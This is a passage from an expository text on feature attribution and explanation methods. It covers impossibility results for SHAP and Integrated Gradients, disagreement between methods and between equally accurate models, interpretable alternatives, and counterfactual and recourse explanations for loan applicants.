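Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, without further knowledge of the model, one cannot safely infer from a positive attribution that more of the feature would raise the output, or from an attribution near zero that the model doesn't use the feature.

A model with one feature shows the problem. Let f(x) = x² − x and take the input x = 1, where the output is 0. The baseline is +√0.6 or −√0.6, each with probability one half. The outputs at these two points are about −0.17 and 1.37, and their average is exactly 0.6, so the attribution is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The slope at x = 1 is +1, so raising x raises the output, even though the negative attribution looks like advice to reduce x.

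The negative number is correct as an answer to its own question, since the output really is 0.6 below the baseline average. It just has no necessary connection with what happens near x = 1. Other models can have the same output at 1, the same average over the baselines and therefore the same attribution, while behaving quite differently:

| Model | Output at x = 1 | Attribution | Output at x = 1.1 |
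|---|---|---|---|
| x² − x | 0 | −0.6 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 − 0.6x | 0 | −0.6 | −0.06 |
| 0.6 up to x = 0.8, falling in a straight line to 0 at x = 0.9, then flat | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the prediction and the attribution can't tell whether raising x would increase the output, reduce it or do nothing.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Here, a method is complete if its attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X is drawn from the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, it gives feature j the same attribution as it would for fⱼ alone. Together, the two properties imply that the attribution of feature j in such a model is fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)].

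The proof also requires two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must include piecewise-linear functions like the third one in the table. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, meet this condition. Second, the baseline must sometimes fall outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a statistical test. Suppose the user wants to know whether the model's output changes when feature j moves by up to δ from its present value. The null hypothesis is that the output stays constant, and the alternative is that it varies substantially. The user decides from the attributions whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false.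 Both are worst-case values over all models in the class.

A perfect test would score 1 on both. A biased coin that rejects 70% of the time, without looking at anything, has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem says that for any test based on a complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no such test can guarantee better results than a coin. The same bound applies if the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls with the feature.

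The proof follows the pattern of the table. Suppose one model is flat near the input and another varies there. Raising or lowering the models only further away, where some of the baselines lie, can shift the average E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)], and with it the attribution, to any desired value. The two models can therefore end up with identical attributions, in which case the test must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability q for both. Its sensitivity is then at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q.

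The theorem rules out reliable inference from attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity to the model's behaviour near the input. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misstates it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. The paper's own impossibility result is separate and concerns ranking correlated features.

### Tests on trained networks

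This may be a worst case. Nobody trains a network to be flat around one applicant and steep just outside, so attributions could still be informative about the models people actually use.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on real data. They repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy, computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions for various features, and compared the attributions with the networks' actual behavior on two tasks. The recourse task was to tell whether the output rose or fell with a feature, for example in data on wine quality. The spurious-feature task was to tell whether the output varied with a feature at all, for example in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Moving the cut-off between the two answers traces a curve of sensitivity against specificity, and random guessing gives a diagonal line.

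Both methods stayed close to the diagonal, and the tests were no more accurate than random guessing. Accuracy above 50% would not have been enough to show that they worked, because one answer can be much more common than the other. If 80% of features are flat, a test that always answers "flat" is right 80% of the time, even though it cannot tell flat features from the rest.

These experiments largely answer the objection for neural networks, since nobody built the networks to mislead. The question remains open for simpler models, where attributions are more likely to work.

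### When attributions are informative

Someone who knows that a model is linear can calculate a feature's slope from its attribution. Mario's savings were $10,000 below the average and had an attribution of +16 points, so each extra $1,000 lowers the score by 1.6 points. Mario can calculate this only if he knows the average. If his savings equalled the average, the attribution would be zero whatever the slope, so he couldn't calculate the slope from it.

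Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend this idea to other kinds of model. They start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that give the observed prediction. Then they ask how many of these the explanation excludes. The explanation counts as informative only if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

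By this standard, SHAP and anchors are uninformative if the model may be any decision tree, however deep. A deep enough tree can give almost any output at the sampled inputs and compensate elsewhere, so that the explanation stays the same. Both methods become informative if the tree is shallow. Gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model may be any differentiable function. Counterfactuals become informative when the function's steepness is limited, and gradients when its curvature is also limited. The negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations.

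The gradient is by definition the right tool for a tiny change in one feature, but it is hard to know what counts as tiny. A user who knows only that the slope is 1 cannot tell what the output will be half a unit away. If the user also knows that the slope can change by at most 2 per unit, they can tell that the output will keep rising for at least half a unit as the feature increases. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest giving users information about the model's stability along with the explanation. A lender that uses a shallow tree could do this easily, or it could show the applicant the tree itself.

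Many attributions together can support a conclusion that a single one can't, but they can also mislead. Researchers often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a whole dataset and drop the feature if the average is near zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this can remove a feature the output depends on, even when its SHAP values are exactly zero on all of the data. In their example, the data lie on a ring and the output depends on both coordinates. Marginal SHAP also runs the model on points off the ring, where its outputs can be chosen so that every SHAP value for the first coordinate cancels to zero.

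A simple repair is to compute SHAP values after shuffling each column of the data separately, which produces the same kind of unrealistic combinations that marginal SHAP uses internally. If a feature's SHAP values are zero across all these combinations, the model doesn't depend on the feature there, and the feature is safe to drop. If their average is small, the same conclusion holds approximately. A version of this result also holds for Kernel SHAP. This helps a scientist choose features, but it doesn't explain why a particular applicant got a particular score.

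Other methods fall outside the theorem because they lack linearity, completeness or both. Conditional SHAP is not linear in the model, as Sundararajan and Najmi show, but with a single feature it coincides with the marginal version, so it also gives −0.6 in the example above. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness as too restrictive, and builds its attributions from very simple functions. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, has neither property. Its calculation only compares scores with each other, so adding the same constant to all of them would change their sum and nothing else. The theorem therefore does not show whether these methods work, which would have to be tested against the behaviour the user cares about.

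### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding on the question first and then running the model to answer it. To find out what "bad" contributes to the review, a user can delete the word and look at the new score. Kernel SHAP had already made this query and got 0.4, but it averaged that number with the effect of adding "bad" to an empty text, so the useful number does not appear in its output.

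To check whether a model uses a feature near some input, the user can try random values of the feature within a distance δ and see whether the output moves. If the feature truly has no effect there, the output never changes, so the specificity is 1. For the sensitivity, the user needs a limit L on how much the output can change per unit of the feature. With n queries, and with ε as the scale of variation that matters, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the sensitivity is

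1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

If 2ε/Lδ is 0.04, for example, 100 queries detect the dependence with a probability of about 98%. The limit L is an assumption about the model, like those in Günther and colleagues' positive results, but here it only determines how many queries are enough. A change in the output proves dependence even if L is wrong.

A question about one feature takes few model runs, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Trying ten values for each of six features, in every combination, takes a million runs. Developers also have to make a vague question such as "which features matter?" precise before they can query the model. Attributions may still help them decide what to try first, just as highlighted snow led students to suspect the wolf classifier, but they need the queries to confirm or refute the suspicion.

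Querying the model also requires access to it. A bank can run its model on Mario's application with $10,000 more in savings and see that the score falls from 30% to 14%. Mario has only the explanation the bank gives him, and if that is a list of SHAP values, he cannot work out from it how the extra savings would change his score.

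## Why explanations of the same prediction disagree

A bank that sends Mario a list of SHAP values could easily have sent him a different list. Another explanation method might put other features at the top for the same model, because methods measure different things about a model. There are also often several models that fit the data and predict default equally well, and the same method might put other features at the top for another of them.

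### Different methods, one model

LIME and Kernel SHAP fit the same kind of linear surrogate but weight the altered copies differently, which was enough to change the weight of "bad" in the "not bad" review. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, all find the linear model that best imitates the black box over some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error, which can mean comparing outputs or slopes.

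Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. No matter how well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the worst error of the best linear model over all inputs. So unless the black box is itself linear, no method can be best everywhere, and users have to decide which changes to the input they care about.

Methods can disagree even about a linear model, because they measure different quantities. For Mario's savings, the gradient is −1.6 points per $1,000 and the SHAP value is +16 points. If a feature has a steep gradient but the applicant's value is average, it will rank near the top by gradient but at the bottom by SHAP value.

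Explanations can also disagree because they measure the model's output on different scales. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) describes a model that is almost certain of its answer because two cues support it. Removing one cue lowers the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), from 4.5 to 2.8, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The cue therefore looks important in log-odds but negligible in probability. In Delaunay's tests, Kernel SHAP on log-odds was better at detecting redundant cues and worse at detecting cues that count only in combination.

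Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees compared the top features, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

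The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images. One of their models was a neural network trained on data about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of features were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on image patches, but two gradient methods had a correlation of almost zero on individual pixels.

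Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better. Of the 14 people who had met disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, 36% had no way to resolve them, and 14% suggested measuring fidelity to the model. Relying on intuition is risky for finding errors, because the explanation that looks wrong may be the one that reveals a flaw, such as a model's reliance on snow.

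Another response is to train the model so that explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This removes the inconvenience of conflicting explanations, but agreement doesn't show that an explanation answers the user's question. In the earlier one-feature example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both gave −0.6, which would mislead someone who wanted to know the effect of a small increase.

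### Different models, one method

Suppose that in all of a lender's records, a customer's current-account balance is exactly a quarter of their savings. The average applicant has $12,000 in savings and a balance of $3,000, while Mario has $2,000 and $500. Model A uses only savings and lowers the risk score by 1.6 points for every $1,000. Model B uses only the balance and lowers the score by 6.4 points for every $1,000. Model C uses both at half those rates. For any past customer, the three models give the same score, and they all give Mario a risk score of 30%.

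| Model | SHAP value of savings | SHAP value of balance | Mario's score with $10,000 more in savings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +16 | 0 | 14% |
| B | 0 | +16 | 30% |
| C | +8 | +8 | 22% |

Each explanation is correct for its own model. The lender refuses anyone above 17%, so increasing only his savings would get Mario a loan under model A but not under B or C. We can't tell from the records which model is right, because they contain nobody with high savings and a low balance.

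These are marginal SHAP values, which vary the two features separately. The conditional version would give +8 and +8 for all three models, since knowing a customer's savings also reveals the balance. The explanations would then agree, but they would not show the difference that matters to Mario.

The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film that shows four conflicting accounts of a murder. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds that a training procedure may favour one of these models, for example the simplest, even though the data don't show that it is the true one. This ambiguity is a serious problem for scientists who treat a model's features as discoveries. According to *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), it is already established that equally accurate models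 of gene activity disagree about which genes matter.

### A comparison across 24 datasets

Real features are rarely as closely tied as in this example, so it doesn't show how often explanations differ in practice. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five models on each of 24 datasets from fields including medicine, finance and criminal justice. Four were built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest), and the fifth was a logistic regression, which is linear. Thackshanaramana kept only the test cases that all five models labelled the same, 68.3% on average, and calculated SHAP values for each model. Thackshanaramana then compared the models' feature rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

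In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the linear model. In 76.8% of pairs, the explanations differed on at least one of the top three features. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both XGBoost and logistic regression labelled high-risk, the main feature in the explanation was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression.

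The pattern also appeared with LIME, but was much weaker. On the five datasets where Thackshanaramana tried it, pairs of tree models averaged 0.658 and mixed pairs 0.580, a gap of 0.078. This is less than a third of the 0.261 gap found with SHAP on all 24 datasets. LIME fits a linear surrogate to every model, which may hide some of the differences.

The models in this study differed even when they made the same prediction. Two models counted as agreeing if they gave the same label, even if one estimated the risk at 51% and the other at 95%. The logistic regression was also less accurate, averaging 79.2% against about 82% for the tree models. A linear model can't represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature, so it often has to compute a different function from a tree model, even when both give the same label.

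Thackshanaramana concludes that model family drives the disagreement, relying most on a test in which XGBoost models trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly. But XGBoost makes no random choices with its default settings, so a new seed produces the same model. Neural networks do depend on the seed, and average agreement between pairs of them was only 0.552, hardly more than the 0.525 for linear and tree models in the same comparison. The choice of family clearly matters, but retraining within a family can matter almost as much. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also warns that low agreement between attributions does not prove that two models work by different mechanisms.

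### Giving one reason for one decision

A loan officer who has to tell Mario why the bank refused him can ignore most of this disagreement, because the bank used one model and what another model would have relied on doesn't explain what this one did. If the methods disagree about the bank's model, the officer can run it on a changed application and tell Mario the result.

But the officer should not present the reason as a fact about Mario's finances, because if the bank had happened to choose model B, it would have given his account balance as the reason. The bank should also check whether other good models would have led to a refusal at all. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) argues that if equally good models give different decisions, and the decision maker has no good reason to think its own model is better, the person affected has grounds to contest the decision.

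If the models agree on the refusal but not on the reason, the decision may be sound even though the explanation is fragile. Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the rank correlations between several models' explanations of the same case. A fifth model agreed with the other four 89.2% of the time when their average was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana would have a person review the cases below 0.5. These cut-offs come from the same datasets as the test, so they may work less well elsewhere. A bank also needs several trained models to use them.

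A lender could also combine many models into one and explain the combination. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) finds this promising but not a full solution. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) notes that there may also be many equally good combinations. The lender would have to make its decisions with the combined model, or the explanation would describe a model the lender doesn't use.

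### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders and courts should avoid the problem by using models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

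An explanation can also match the predictions and still give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant, so if people get 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

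Rudin rejects the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate, as a myth for data with meaningful features, and offers a three-rule alternative to COMPAS. The alternative predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

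Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, found the same for loans. They used data that the credit-scoring company FICO had released for a competition to explain black-box models. Boosted trees were right 72.3% of the time and a neural network 72.2%, while an interpretable model that adds up several small risk scores reached 73.8%. With margins of about two points, these scores are effectively tied. A single decision tree with seven end points also reached about 72%.

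They attribute this to noise. Nobody can predict perfectly who will default, and a complicated model tends to learn accidents of the training data. Analysts therefore have to use simpler models, many of which perform about equally well, and some of those are simple enough to read. By contrast, a black box's outputs contain no noise, so a model that imitates it faithfully has to reproduce every irregularity in them. This is why it can be easier to find a simple model that predicts defaults well than one that matches the lender's black box.

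Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how well interpretable models perform. Rudin admits that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies earn money by keeping models secret.

### How far the argument reaches

It can be exactly true that $10,000 more in savings would bring Mario's score down to 14%, even though this describes only a tiny part of what the model does. The claim that explanations must be wrong is therefore too strong for local ones. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly treats local explanations as separate tools that researchers should test and refine instead of abandoning. But these arguments apply only to explanations that somebody has checked against the model, and Mario can't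 check his.

For some tasks, nobody knows of an interpretable model that is accurate enough. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) accepts Rudin's point for tables but doubts that it extends to images and sound, and notes that organisations may be unable to replace older systems. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, agrees that complex networks dominate vision and language, where the right answer usually doesn't depend on chance. Her proposed rule would allow a black box in these cases, so the exceptions limit the rule's scope without refuting it, and they don't cover a lender with a table of 20 features.

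Interpretable models also disagree with each other. In the FICO data, scrambling the data on how much of their credit limit applicants were using raised the error of a logistic regression by 23% but had no effect on the additive model, which relied more on the number of recent credit inquiries. For the COMPAS data, the same paper shows a collection of 1,365 good small decision trees. Rudin and colleagues see this variety as an advantage, since experts can choose a model that is fairer or fits their knowledge better. For an applicant, it means that the stated reason is true of the lender's model but depends on which model the lender chose. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) finds that the problem is even worse for flexible models, so switching to black boxes would not help.

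Reading a reason off a decision tree's path can also mislead, because the path may include conditions that made no difference. Suppose a tree first splits applicants by income and then, on both branches, refuses anyone with low savings. The path for an applicant with low income and low savings includes both conditions, although income didn't affect the refusal. *No silver bullet* shows that such reasons can contain many irrelevant conditions, and recommends computing correct reasons that would no longer be correct if any condition were removed. A computer can do this quickly for decision trees.

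### A language model built to be interpretable

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to extend the interpretable approach to language, where Rudin concedes that black boxes lead. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, then used software to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with these concepts.

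A layer near the end of the network represents the text in terms of these concepts, plus a remainder that the labels don't cover. The score of each possible next token is the sum of contributions from the concepts and the remainder, so the breakdown is exact and needs no surrogate. The model learns by filling in hidden tokens, so hiding a word to test its effect doesn't produce the kind of strange input that causes trouble for LIME and SHAP.

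The concept layer contains 4% of the parameters. In experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, adding it reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

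These are strong results for a partly interpretable model, but the exact breakdown covers only the last step, from concepts to tokens. An ordinary large network still determines which concepts are active, through a calculation a person can't follow. A user could learn that a concept such as "medical advice" raised a word's score without learning why that concept was active. The Rashomon problem also remains, since another model trained with the same concepts could predict the same word for different reasons.

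## What a refused applicant can do with an explanation

Mario's bank could give him a counterfactual explanation, telling him what would have got his loan approved. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the lender would have offered a loan if that income had been £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. A lender can give one without revealing how its model works.

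An explanation can be true of the model and still be useless to the applicant. It may describe a change the applicant cannot make, or leave out an easier way to get approved.

### Searching for the nearest approval

A lender's model might approve millions of imaginary applications that differ from the real one, so the method looks for one that differs as little as possible. Training adjusts a model's weights, whereas Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input. They look for the input x′ that solves

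arg min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first term penalises inputs whose output misses the target, and the second penalises large changes. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. Because it can get stuck on a poor solution, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. They suggest showing people some of the other results too, since there may be several ways to get approved and the smallest change is not always the most helpful.

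The result depends on the choice of d. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each feature by the amount that feature normally varies, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the typical distance between a person's value and the median value. Without this scaling, the answer could depend on whether the lender records savings in dollars or in thousands of dollars. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged, so the explanation is shorter.

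Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicts American law students' first-year grades from their college grades, entrance-exam score and race. When they measured distance by squared, unscaled changes, the search mostly altered the college grades. When they also restricted race to the two values in the data, the search produced impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the recommended distance, the college grades stayed the same and the exam score changed. For one black student, the explanation was that the model would have predicted an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white.

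Applicants can't follow an explanation as advice if it would require them to change their race, but it gives them strong grounds for contesting the prediction because it shows that the model's output depends on race. To help someone get a better result next time, the search for an explanation needs a further restriction on which features it may change.

### A lender with a simple rule

Consider a lender that approves an application when

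2 × (years of credit history) + (savings in thousands of dollars) ≥ 20

An applicant with 4 years of credit history and $6,000 in savings scores 14, so the lender refuses. The average applicant has 10 years and $7,000 and scores 27. Here, each feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average, which gives 2 × (4 − 10) = −12 for credit history and 6 − 7 = −1 for savings. A letter that gave the reasons in this order would put the short credit history first.

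This correctly explains why the applicant scores below average, but it is poor advice. One more year of history would raise the score only to 16, and reaching 20 would take three years. Another $6,000 in savings would also raise it to 20, as soon as the applicant could find the money. Savings have a small attribution only because this applicant has almost as much as the average one. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that in more complicated models, an attribution may not even show whether more or less of a feature would help.

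A counterfactual search will find the missing 6 points, but the distance determines where:

| Distance | Change in history | Change in savings |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, unscaled | +2.4 years | +$1,200 |
| Absolute changes, unscaled | +3 years | none |
| Absolute changes, scaled by a typical deviation of 4 years and $12,000 | none | +$6,000 |

The first two rows measure savings in thousands of dollars. All three changes lead to approval, and each is the nearest by its own measure. In the last row, the nearest change is to savings because other applicants' savings vary so widely, but that doesn't show that this applicant can easily find $6,000.

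### Explaining the decision instead of the score

SHAP values divide the score of 14 among the features, but the applicant wants to know why the lender refused. In the three-feature example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, the feature with the largest share of the score made no difference to the decision. They also show that computing SHAP values for the decision itself, coded as 1 or 0, is not enough.

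Their second example can be retold with two lenders and two warning flags, such as a missed payment and a recent overdraft. Lender A refuses anyone with at least one flag, while lender B refuses only people with both. Both lenders refuse an applicant who has both flags. Relative to an applicant with no flags, each flag has a SHAP value of 0.5 at both lenders. But the applicant needs different advice for each lender, because lender A will approve them only if they clear both flags, while lender B will approve them if they clear either one.

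Fernández-Loría and colleagues instead define an explanation as a set of features for which replacing all the values changes the decision but replacing only some of them does not. Lender A's decision has one explanation, the pair of flags, while lender B's has two, each a single flag. A lender can also rate how hard each feature is to change, so that the search considers easy changes first. When a system warns a patient about a heart attack, rating sex as impossible to change excludes the useless explanation that a woman would have received no warning.

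The explanation still depends on which values replace the applicant's own. In their comparisons with SHAP, Fernández-Loría and colleagues replace a feature with its average. For the applicant with 4 years of history, an average history of 10 years raises the score to 26 and reverses the refusal, while average savings of $7,000 raise it only to 15. So this method also gives history as the reason and leaves out savings, although larger savings would be enough to reverse the refusal. For applicants who want advice, Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest using values from similar applicants whom the lender approved. Anyone approved with 4 years of history must have at least $12,000 in savings, so this comparison would give savings as the reason.

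### How often the listed reasons lead nowhere

American lenders commonly choose the reasons in their refusal letters by SHAP or LIME, according to Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*. They propose choosing features by whether changing them would help. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of possible changes to it that would get the applicant approved:

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a is a possible change to feature j )

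The change a includes any unavoidable effects on other features, such as growing older while a credit history gets longer. A score of 0 means no change to the feature would lead to approval, and a score of 1 means any change would. In one of the paper's examples, a model rejects a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve them with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would also lead to approval, so having a guarantor scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't choose to change it.

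For the simple lender, suppose the applicant can add up to $10,000 in savings, in whole thousands, and can wait at most two years. Five of the ten possible increases in savings are enough to reverse the refusal, so savings scores 0.5. History scores 0, although it has by far the larger SHAP value. Anyone who can run the model can calculate these scores, whatever kind of model it is.

Cheon and colleagues tested the usual practice on three public consumer credit datasets: 5,842 records released by FICO, the 1,000 German records, and 120,268 records from a Kaggle contest. They trained several models on each dataset. For every person a model rejected, they listed the four features with the largest SHAP or LIME values and checked whether changing any one of them could lead to approval. The table gives the percentage of rejected applicants for whom no single listed feature could.

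| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP | SHAP, changeable features only | Best possible list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | Logistic regression | 92.7% | 77.3% | 70.3% | 59.0% |
| FICO | XGBoost | 93.2% | 82.3% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| German | Logistic regression | 91.7% | 100.0% | 65.1% | 25.8% |
| German | XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.1% | 67.3% | 31.8% |
| Kaggle | Logistic regression | 65.5% | 46.8% | 33.1% | 27.6% |
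| Kaggle | XGBoost | 41.8% | 43.3% | 30.6% | 24.0% |

The last column is the percentage of people for whom no single feature would have been enough, so even a perfect list from LIME or SHAP would not have helped them. With logistic regression on the FICO data, a helpful feature existed for 41% of rejected applicants, and SHAP's list included one for a little over half of those applicants. On the German data, a helpful feature existed for about three quarters, but SHAP's lists never included one.

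That result is partly because only 9 of the 36 German features can change. But removing the unchangeable features from the ranking still left 65.1% of the lists with nothing useful. Even if people can change a feature in principle, changing it may not help a particular applicant, or may not help enough.

Lists based on responsiveness scores contain, by construction, only features that could lead to approval, which explains their perfect results in the same test. Cheon and colleagues worked with records and did not test whether real applicants who received such lists got more loans.

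Even a well-chosen feature can mislead if the letter doesn't say how much it should change and in which direction. Cheon and colleagues trained another XGBoost model on a version of the Kaggle data with exact amounts. One rejected applicant was using 99% of the available credit. Cutting this to 66% would have led to approval, but cutting it to 55% would not, and approval became possible again only below about 50%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that could lead to approval was a drop of at least 581. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists contained even one feature that could lead to approval when changed in the direction people would expect, without gaps like the one around 55%.

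In those two cases, the lender should repair the model rather than write better letters. An applicant should not be able to get a loan by earning less. Cheon and colleagues note that a linear model would rule out gaps like the one between 66% and 50%.

### Refusals that no action can change

Some applicants cannot get approved whatever they change, even if they change several features together. Cheon and colleagues call these results fixed predictions. On the FICO data, fixed predictions made up 22.2% of rejections by the logistic regression, 31.3% by a random forest and 53.1% by XGBoost. The three models rejected nearly the same share of applicants, between 56% and 59%, so a lender that compared only rejection rates would miss a large difference in how many applicants have no way to get approved. On the Kaggle data, only 0.2% of the random forest's rejections were fixed.

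An accurate model can do this. Suppose a lender knows only whether applicants are at least 60 years old and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings. Among younger applicants with high savings, 30 out of 40 repaid. Among older applicants, 10 out of 40 with high savings repaid, as did 10 out of 30 with low savings. The most accurate model approves younger applicants with high savings and rejects everyone else. Of the 70 older applicants, 20 would have repaid, but saving more will not get any of them a loan.

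SHAP still ranks features in such cases. For one fixed prediction on the FICO data, the ranking included the average age of the applicant's accounts and the share of revolving credit in use. Both look like things a person could improve with patience.

Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold explanations from people with fixed predictions and notify developers or regulators. Notifying them makes sense, but withholding the explanation does not, because an applicant like Mario, whose employment record contains an error, needs to see the reasons to find it. Lenders would do better to give the reasons and add that no change the applicant can make would lead to approval under the present model.

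### What counts as possible

Someone has to decide which changes are possible before anyone can calculate a responsiveness score or call a prediction fixed. Cheon and colleagues wrote down only limits that nobody would dispute. Age can't change at will, a count of late payments must be a whole number, and a person without a savings account has no savings balance. They did not consider whether a particular person can afford to save or has a relative willing to act as guarantor.

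Such loose limits can make a feature look more useful than it is, but not less. If no change works under loose limits, none will work under stricter ones, so the true percentages of fixed predictions are at least as high as those reported. Positive scores depend more on the limits. In the simple lender's case, savings score 0.5 if the applicant can add up to $10,000. For the same model and application, the score rises to 0.95 if the limit is $100,000 and falls to 0 if it is $5,000. The score also counts every possible increase equally, as if the applicant were as likely to save $10,000 as $1,000.

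Another assumption is that the lender will keep the same rule. Wachter and colleagues limit their advice to what would succeed under the current model. Suppose the applicant takes a year to save the $6,000, and the lender meanwhile raises the passing score from 20 to 24. The applicant returns with 5 years of history and $12,000, scores 22 and is refused again. A lender could promise to honour its explanation for a year or two, but giving an explanation doesn't commit it to do so.

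### When one change causes another

The applicant's credit history gets longer while they save. Someone who saves $2,000 a year gains 2 points a year from savings and another 2 from history, so the score reaches 20 after a year and a half, with $9,000 in the account. The counterfactual explanation gave $12,000 as the savings needed because it held history fixed.

Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats features as independent. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build, and that assuming independence is reasonable for someone checking a record for errors, since a wrong entry for one feature need not affect the others. This is a good defence for applicants who want to correct their records, but not for those planning what to do.

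Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, propose searching for the cheapest action instead of the nearest input. In their example, a lender approves an applicant when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which comes to $200,000. If each feature changes alone, the applicant needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people save 30% of their salary:

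balance = 0.3 × salary + U

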